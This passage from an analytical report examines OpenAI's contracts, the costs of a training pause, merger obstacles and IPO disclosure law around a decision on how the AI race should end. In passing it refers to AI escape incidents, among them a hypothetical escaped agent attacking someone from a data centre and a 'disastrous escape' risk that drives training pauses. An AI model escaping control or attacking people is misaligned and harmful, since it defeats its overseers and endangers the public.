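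OpenAI also has projects with other governments, such as the 1-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi that it announced in May 2025. The United Arab Emirates would have to admit inspectors there, so an agreement between only the United States and China would not cover everything OpenAI uses.

### What a six-month pause would cost

The Oracle contract gives a rough idea of the cost. Suppose that:

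- OpenAI pays the $300 billion in equal amounts over five years.
- Oracle has delivered all the computers.
- OpenAI must pay whether or not it uses them.
- OpenAI uses 40% of them for training and the rest for customers and other work.

The contract's total and length come from press reports, and the rest is invented for the example. OpenAI would pay $60 billion a year, or $30 billion during a six-month pause. Training computers would account for 40% of the six-month payment, or $12 billion. The full $30 billion is well above OpenAI's revenue for all of 2025.

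Equal payments are unlikely, because Oracle is still building. On 20 November, the company said its campus in Abilene, Texas, was nearly complete and its next large one, Shackelford, was about to receive its first Nvidia systems (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). Payments that started at $20 billion a year and rose by $20 billion each year would also total $300 billion over five years. A six-month pause would then leave $4 billion worth of training computers idle in the first year and $20 billion worth in the fifth, so OpenAI can afford a long pause more easily now than later in the contract.

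Some of the computers might stay in use. ChatGPT kept running during the September pause, and OpenAI could use some training chips to serve customers or run safety tests. It has less freedom to rent them out, because the CoreWeave contract lets it sell services that run on the machines but requires CoreWeave's agreement to resell the computing capacity.

What OpenAI owes CoreWeave during a pause would also depend on who ordered it and which company the order covered. Their contract lists "government actions or restrictions" among the events that can excuse a company for failing to perform, but it does not excuse OpenAI from paying for services it receives. OpenAI would get no relief if it chose to pause on its own. If a regulator told OpenAI to stop training, CoreWeave could still supply the computers and OpenAI would still owe the money. If the regulator instead told CoreWeave to switch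 the computers off, OpenAI would generally owe nothing while they were off and could probably cancel the order after 30 days.

An agency could make a halt much cheaper for OpenAI by having governments send the order to data centres, but suppliers would bear the loss. A fairer arrangement would let OpenAI postpone part of its payments during an official pause and add the missed months to the end of the contract. Suppliers would charge for that flexibility, and their lenders would want a say. OpenAI could ask for such terms in new contracts without waiting for a treaty.

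### What a merger would do to the contracts

Either OpenAI or CoreWeave can transfer their whole contract in a merger without the other's consent. CoreWeave has blacked out the text that follows this rule, though, and that text may contain exceptions.

OpenAI would find it harder to share its CoreWeave computers with a joint research body. It can share them with a company it controls, meaning one in which it owns more than half the voting rights. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each owned a third of the new body, none would control it. OpenAI would need CoreWeave's consent to transfer the contract to the body, though CoreWeave couldn't unreasonably refuse. The version of the "Demis plan" that looks easier under competition law could therefore need more permission from suppliers.

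Nobody outside the companies knows whether Microsoft, Oracle or Amazon could block a transfer. Even if none of them could, Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models, which runs through 2032, would cause trouble. It is unclear from the published summaries whether the licence would cover models OpenAI built with Google and Anthropic. Google would hardly want to hand its research to Microsoft, or to see the merged lab's products appear first on Azure instead of its own cloud.

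The licence also weakens the argument that a merger would end the race. Since October 2025 Microsoft has been free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it stayed outside the merger, it would be a very rich rival that already had OpenAI's models. The labs would have to bring Microsoft in, buy back its rights or persuade it to accept the same limits.

Exclusive deals would also need renegotiating. Amazon's rights to distribute Frontier could clash with Google's plans for its own cloud. Cerebras, which makes unusually large, fast AI chips, has agreed to supply OpenAI with 750 megawatts of computing power. Its *Risk Factors*, published with its share offering, say the OpenAI contract restricts it from selling certain products to some named competitors. The names aren't public, but if one of those companies joined the merger, the restriction would make little sense.

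The merged lab might not save as much money as supporters hope. OpenAI and Anthropic together have about $1.4 trillion in computing contracts, and Anthropic can't freely cancel $441.7 billion of its share. The merged lab could stop running two similar training projects, but it might have to keep paying for both sets of computers.

Several investors would be on both sides of the merger negotiation. Amazon added $5 billion to its Anthropic stake in April, according to devtake's *Cerebras files for an IPO again*. Google is also an Anthropic shareholder, and in November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in the company and Nvidia up to $10 billion. An investor with shares in both labs would want the terms to favour whichever stake was worth more to it.

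These companies also sell to the labs, and suppliers usually prefer two large customers to one. OpenAI and Anthropic account for about 89% of the contracts that AIStockWire tracks. A combined lab could demand much lower prices, so an investor might gain on its shares in the lab but lose on its sales to it. OpenAI's directors would need advisers with no financial interest in those shares or sales.

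### Why partners may prefer neither

Most partners have planned for OpenAI to keep growing. Oracle told investors in November that it had all the money it needed to fulfil the contract. It expects to start generating more cash than it spends in the second half of its 2028 financial year. That half begins in December 2027, about six weeks after Altman's deadline. If OpenAI's decision led it to slow down, Oracle would be affected just as it hoped to start earning its money back.

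Cerebras also expects OpenAI to provide a substantial part of its revenue over the next several years. It has borrowed $1 billion from OpenAI at 6% interest, and might have to repay the loan immediately if the contract ended for any reason other than a serious breach by OpenAI.

Continuing as before also carries risks. OpenAI stopped training twice in three months without an agency or treaty requiring it, and another incident could lead to a longer halt. California's lawsuit could also result in a court order. Suppliers can plan for a slowdown if the timetable is published, but they would have no time to find other customers in an emergency halt.

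If OpenAI uses CoreWeave's machines unlawfully, CoreWeave can make OpenAI cover the resulting claims against it, but can't end the contract on those grounds. It can suspend service in only a few situations, such as when a court or regulator requires it. If an escaped AI agent attacked someone from CoreWeave's data centre, CoreWeave might have to wait for an official order or a request from OpenAI before cutting off service. Nobody has tested in court whether an agent's actions would count as OpenAI's use of the machines.

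Partners could also back the wrong lab. If Anthropic or Google pulled far ahead, OpenAI might struggle to meet its commitments. Oracle would be badly exposed, because OpenAI is the only customer behind the roughly $300 billion that AIStockWire lists for Oracle.

### Could common rules help partners?

OpenAI's partners could gain from an agency even if it slowed every lab down. If OpenAI pauses alone, its customers can move to a lab that keeps releasing better models. They have less reason to leave if every leading lab follows the same limits, which makes OpenAI more likely to be able to pay its suppliers. Banks and hospitals might also be more willing to buy safer models.

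This argument is strongest for Oracle, which depends heavily on one lab, and reasonably strong for Microsoft, which earns a share of OpenAI's sales. It is weaker for Nvidia, because Anthropic or Google might buy more chips if OpenAI paused alone and bought fewer. A limit on all the labs could reduce demand from all of them, and Nvidia would have no other large customers to make up the loss.

Common rules would not remove the bill for idle computers either. In the Oracle example, OpenAI would owe the same $30 billion during a six-month pause whether or not its rivals stopped too. If they did stop, OpenAI would have a better chance of keeping the customers whose payments help cover that bill.

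## What would the choice mean for a 2027 stock market listing?

OpenAI needs a lot of new money to pay for its computers and plans to raise some of it by selling shares to the public in the first half of 2027. If it keeps to that plan, it will list at least three months before Altman's deadline, so investors could buy the shares before OpenAI chooses how it wants the race to end. American law allows this, provided OpenAI tells them honestly what it has and hasn't decided. But choosing first would be fairer to investors and legally safer for the company.

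### A listing that keeps slipping

In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion from private investors at a valuation of $852 billion, according to 钛媒体's *OpenAI 考虑 1.2 万亿美元融资，拟将首次公开募股推迟至 2027 年*. In June it sent the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) a confidential draft of its S-1, the registration statement a company files before selling shares to the public.

By the end of that month OpenAI was already thinking of waiting until 2027 to list. Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*). SpaceX's shares had also jumped and then tumbled after its listing. In August Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told staff that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*).

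Altman ruled out a 2026 listing in his Fortune interview on 11 September. He said that, given the safety problems, "right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public" (Ma, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, 2026). He also said OpenAI needed to be able to make decisions that weren't obviously in its shareholders' interest. A month later he told staff about the three paths.

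Safety can't fully explain why OpenAI delayed its listing. The delay began before the July attack on Hugging Face, at a time when the company was worried about the market and its valuation. The summer's incidents then gave Altman a better reason to keep waiting.

In the meantime, OpenAI turned back to private investors. By mid-September they had offered to invest at a valuation of $1.2 trillion, while OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion, according to Dina's *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (2026). That month the company planned to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By 1 December it had cut this to no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion because investors were less interested than it had expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*.

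The same article puts the listing in the first half of 2027. It doesn't name the report its figures come from, so they deserve some caution. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO*, published a day later, gives the same targets and adds that OpenAI had raised about $11 billion.

Even a listing on 30 June, the last day of that period, would come 15 weeks before the mid-October deadline. But the listing has been delayed before, and a further delay of four months would put it after the deadline.

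### What would a delay cost shareholders?

Investors often value a company by estimating how much cash it will produce each year and marking down the later amounts, because money next year is worth less to them than money today. With a discount rate r and yearly cash flows C<sub>1</sub>, C<sub>2</sub> and so on:

value = C<sub>1</sub>/(1 + r) + C<sub>2</sub>/(1 + r)<sup>2</sup> + …

Suppose limits on training delayed all of OpenAI's cash flows by a year. Each cash flow's present value would be divided by an extra (1 + r), so the total would fall to value/(1 + r). At a 15% discount rate, $1.25 trillion would become about $1.087 trillion, and shareholders would lose $163 billion, or 13%.

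The valuation in this example comes from the December report, and the rest is invented. The loss depends heavily on the length of the delay and the discount rate:

| Delay to all cash flows | Loss at 10% | Loss at 15% | Loss at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | $29 billion | $42 billion | $55 billion |
| One year | $114 billion | $163 billion | $208 billion |
| Two years | $217 billion | $305 billion | $382 billion |

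The 90-day row follows a suggestion in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) that boards model a delay of that length before they approve a launch. Sharma wants to know whether a company could use its own safeguards without causing a financial crisis.

The method exaggerates some costs of a pause and misses others. It treats all of OpenAI's income as arriving a year late, but ChatGPT would keep earning money while training was paused. It also delays OpenAI's expenses by a year, though computing suppliers would probably still want to be paid on time. If OpenAI paused alone, it could also lose customers for good, which the method doesn't count.

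A delay might even be worth what it costs shareholders. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a disastrous escape makes the business worthless. Shareholders would break even on a one-year delay if it cut that chance to 8%, because 0.92 divided by 1.15 is 0.80, which matches the 80% chance of avoiding such an escape without a delay. That is a lot to expect from one year of safety work, but restraint and shareholders' interests don't always conflict.

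### What OpenAI would have to tell investors

OpenAI can keep its S-1 confidential while SEC staff review it. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, it must then publish the S-1 and the earlier drafts at least 15 days before its road show, when executives pitch the shares to investors. Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading 24 days later. On the same timetable, OpenAI would publish in early June to list on 30 June, about four months before Altman's deadline.

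The S-1 must set out risk factors, the main reasons buying the shares could turn out badly. It must also describe known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to materially affect the company's finances.

Under SEC guidance on known trends, managers can leave out an uncertain event if they conclude that it isn't reasonably likely to happen. Otherwise, they must assume it will happen, and they must describe it unless they conclude that a material effect isn't reasonably likely.

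OpenAI could probably omit a treaty from the known trends it discloses to investors, since nobody is negotiating one. It could hardly omit training pauses, since it paused training twice in 2026. It would also have to explain the November proposal, in which Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control to it. OpenAI expects to grow by building more capable AI, so investors would want to know when it would stop.

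A company also can't describe something that has already happened as a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Google's parent, Alphabet, because it had discovered a flaw that exposed users' data and then said that its risks hadn't materially changed. If Altman had already decided to support an agency, OpenAI couldn't safely tell investors that it "may" support one.

Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue for damages if an S-1 misstated a material fact or left out one that the rules required or that investors needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can escape liability by showing that they investigated properly, but the company can't.

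Investors can recover at most the difference between the offering price and what the shares are worth later, and the company can reduce that amount by showing that something else caused the fall. If OpenAI sold $80 billion of shares and an undisclosed plan to slow down cut their value by 13%, buyers could claim about $10 billion.

Forecasts in an S-1 are legally riskier than later ones. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects listed companies' forecasts if they come with meaningful warnings, but not forecasts made in connection with an initial public offering. OpenAI would therefore lack that protection if it told investors in its S-1 to expect an automated AI researcher by March 2028, or promised that an agency wouldn't slow its growth. Courts give some weight to specific warnings even where the Act doesn't apply. But in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that even a sincere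 opinion can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed that opinion.

### Could Altman still talk about the three paths?

Before a company publicly files its S-1, it can't offer its shares to the general public, and the SEC may treat publicity that stirs up interest in them as an offer. After the filing, executives can pitch the shares, but the law restricts written offers outside the prospectus, the part of the S-1 that investors receive. The company can't complete sales until the registration takes effect.

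A company can disclose very little in an early announcement of its offering. Anthropic's announcement, published under the SEC's Rule 135, stated that the company hadn't yet set the price or number of shares and that the notice was not an offer. Interviews can also cause trouble. In 2004 Google added the text of a Playboy interview with its founders to its prospectus because the magazine had published it just before the offering.

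These rules wouldn't stop OpenAI from announcing a policy choice. Within days of filing its own confidential draft, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). In September, about six weeks before Anthropic made its S-1 public, Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. Altman could similarly argue for inspections, but his lawyers would worry much more if he said an agency would make OpenAI the safest AI company to invest in.

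They would also worry about remarks at staff meetings, which OpenAI couldn't count on keeping private because the talk about the three paths leaked within days. If OpenAI left the deadline out of its S-1 and another leak then showed Altman repeating it, investors could reasonably ask which account to believe.

### Would the choice be material?

The Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Basic v. Levinson* sets the usual test for uncertain events. Basic, which made materials for the steel industry, publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks. It then announced a merger with Combustion Engineering in December 1978. Shareholders who had sold after the denials sued because they had missed the higher price.

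Basic argued that merger talks weren't material until the two companies had agreed on a price and structure. The Court disagreed. It ruled that companies must weigh the probability that an event will happen against its likely size, so an unlikely event can still be material if it is big enough. (The SEC applies its "reasonably likely" test to known trends instead, but *Basic* is the standard for deciding whether a statement misleads investors by leaving something out.)

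OpenAI is likely to announce support for an agency, but the announcement would have little direct effect on profits. Binding limits are unlikely by early 2028 but could cost the company a great deal. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an agency delays all of OpenAI's cash flows by a year. The delay would cost $163 billion, or 13% of the company's value, so the expected loss is $16 billion, or 1.3%. The Court set no minimum figure, and investors might well care about a one-in-ten chance of losing 13%. OpenAI should therefore disclose a decision to campaign for an agency that could halt its training, even if it thinks the agency will probably never exist.

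A merger is less likely but would change far more for shareholders. They could end up owning part of a combined lab, or their company could lose its most valuable research to a body run by governments. They might also gain, since a merger would remove OpenAI's main competitors. The Court in *Basic* pointed to signs that a merger had become more probable, such as board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and talks between the companies' leaders, and a remark to staff about the "Demis plan" is not one of these. If OpenAI's board authorised talks with Google or Anthropic, the company would probably have to tell investors before selling them shares.

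Backing neither would change the least, because investors already expect OpenAI to compete. It could still be material if OpenAI had told investors it was working towards an international agency and then quietly given up. Investors would also need to know the risks of staying in the race. Another escape could stop training without warning, and a rival could get far enough ahead to take OpenAI's customers.

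A listing could make the one-year deadline firmer. OpenAI's lawyers would have to ask Altman whether he still intends to decide by October 2027, and then judge whether investors need to know. Any disclosure might be the first official statement about the date, which so far appears only in a leak.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's prospectus is the best guide to what OpenAI might write. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages cover risks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its own models might act harmfully without anyone telling them to. It added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophe.

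Anthropic also told investors that caution costs money. It had delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month to protect it from theft, and it warned that safety measures might slow its progress compared with competitors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month*. Its views on safety could also provoke a "political backlash", according to Stanciuc's (2026) *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*.

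Anthropic updated these warnings within a week, saying in an amendment on 2 November that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress, as Rijo reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). OpenAI would also have to update its warnings if its research target or its position on the three paths changed between filing and selling shares.

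According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally elects most of the board. The founders have 50.1% of the vote on matters put to shareholders in general. Public shareholders therefore have little say. OpenAI's public shareholders would have even less say over who sits on the board, because the Foundation alone appoints the directors.

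Anthropic's safeguards have weak points. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Sharma found that outside investors can enforce the trust's terms only if they have held at least 10% of certain voting shares for a year, a stake very few could afford at Anthropic's size. By contrast, California's attorney general can enforce the promises OpenAI made in its restructuring.

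Investors still bought Anthropic's shares, which the company sold at $83 each to raise a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). Trading began on 19 November, with the company valued at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*). The shares closed that day at just over $97, 17% above the offering price, even though US stock indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

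So frightening risk factors don't by themselves scare investors away, but it's less clear whether investors would accept actual limits. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too, and its business plan depends on AI that improves itself. Anthropic's investors accepted a warning and a delay of about a month. OpenAI would be asking more of investors if it told them it supported an agency with the power to stop its training.

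### Would a listing make restraint harder?

Altman said in September that OpenAI had to be free to act against its shareholders' apparent interests. Listed companies report their results every quarter, and analysts compare them with their rivals. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* describes a hypothetical in which OpenAI releases a more powerful chatbot and angry investors blame Anthropic for being too careful. Investors could blame OpenAI in the same way if it paused and Anthropic didn't.

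Anthropic may already have faced this pressure. In September, it considered releasing a new model before its listing to counter the success of GPT-6 Astra, soon after Amodei had called for an industry-wide slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). But the article's sources described the release as a response to a competitor, and Anthropic might have considered it even without a planned listing.

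Owners can also weaken a company's mission gradually. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the deal set up an independent board to protect its social mission. Ben & Jerry's has since accused Unilever of dismissing its chief executive for supporting its activism. The dispute illustrates the argument of Gioino's *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (2026). The comparison is imperfect, because Unilever owned all of Ben & Jerry's, while the OpenAI Foundation would keep its power over the board after a listing.

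Public shareholders would have trouble using the courts to stop OpenAI from slowing down, though thousands of them could bring a case. Investors in a listed public benefit corporation can sue over how its directors balance profit against its public purpose only if together they hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At a $1.25 trillion valuation, $2 million is 0.00016% of OpenAI.

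Winning a shareholder lawsuit over a pause would be much harder than filing one. Delaware law protects directors who make an informed decision without a conflict of interest, unless no sensible person would have made that decision. OpenAI has also promised California that its directors will consider only the mission on safety and security issues. A director could therefore support a costly pause without having to show that it would eventually pay off. Shareholders would have a stronger case if OpenAI had misled them about its willingness to pause.

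Shareholders could still sell their shares. A falling share price would make it more expensive for OpenAI to raise money and would reduce the value of employees' stock, which might lead some employees to leave. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that some investors could pay less for Anthropic because it is a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's successful first day of trading doesn't rule that out, because nobody knows what the same company would have been worth without its public purpose.

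### How a listing could help

A listing could also give OpenAI enough money to pause. In the earlier example of the Oracle contract, idle training computers cost $2 billion a month. A private round of $20 billion would cover ten months of that, while $81.3 billion, the amount Anthropic raised, would cover more than three years. OpenAI would have other uses for the money, and investors would expect most of it to go into growth. But a company struggling to complete a funding round would find it hard to stop work voluntarily.

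Disclosure would also help, because an S-1 would reveal much more about OpenAI's finances, contracts and governance than the company has published so far. But the filing might not include every safety detail, and companies can ask to keep commercially sensitive terms secret.

The State of AI, a commentary site, argues that warning of disaster carried little risk for Anthropic until it had to put those warnings in a prospectus, where investors could sue over them. Altman's claims about how much OpenAI gives up for safety would carry the same risk in an OpenAI prospectus. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advises investors to check whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what a company earns from its best models. A listed OpenAI would have to answer such questions regularly.

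Some large shareholders might even want common limits. An index fund may own shares in Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It loses little if a customer moves from OpenAI to Anthropic, but an AI disaster could damage all its holdings. The same fund probably owns Nvidia, though, which would sell fewer chips if every lab slowed down.

A listing would probably make it harder for OpenAI to slow down alone and a little easier for it to accept limits that also applied to its rivals. It would therefore strengthen both Altman's argument to his staff that OpenAI can't give ground while others keep racing and the case for an agency that could stop them all.

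### Before, at or after the listing?

If OpenAI chose before publishing its S-1, it could explain the choice there, and investors could take it into account when valuing the shares. It would need to do this by about early June to list at the end of that month. Before anyone bought the shares, it could also ask suppliers for more flexible terms and set aside money for a pause.

Investors might pay less for OpenAI if it wanted inspectors to be able to halt its work, and it has already had to lower its target valuation. Backing a merger would be worse for the listing, because investors would struggle to value shares in a company that hoped to stop existing in its current form. OpenAI would probably have to postpone the listing until it knew whether the other labs were interested. Backing neither would be the easiest choice to sell to investors, which gives Altman a financial reason to prefer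 it or to leave the question open.

Choosing during the road show would be the worst option. OpenAI would have to amend the prospectus, give investors time to read the change and perhaps ask them to reconfirm their orders. A leak could force it to do this at short notice. OpenAI would also appear to have picked its position to suit the share sale.

OpenAI could legally leave the choice until October if it really hadn't decided. The S-1 should then include the date of the decision, who will make it, what the options are and how each could affect the business. If OpenAI warned only that "regulation may change", investors wouldn't know that the company might itself campaign for the change.

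OpenAI risks describing the choice as open in its S-1 after Altman has already made it. He already leans towards an agency. If emails later showed that he had settled on one in May, investors who bought in June could argue that the S-1 had been misleading. If an announcement in October then sent the shares below their offering price, those investors would have a reason to sue.

Once listed, OpenAI would have more freedom to stay silent. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that investors can't use the SEC's main anti-fraud rule to sue over silence alone, only over omissions that make a company's statements misleading. OpenAI would have to report a signed merger agreement within four business days, but it would not have to announce that it had let Altman's deadline pass.

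OpenAI's employees would also have more at stake. Companies usually bar staff from selling shares for up to 180 days after a listing, though many now let them sell some earlier. If OpenAI listed on 30 June, a full 180-day ban would last until late December. The company would then choose how the race should end while many of its employees held shares they couldn't yet sell.
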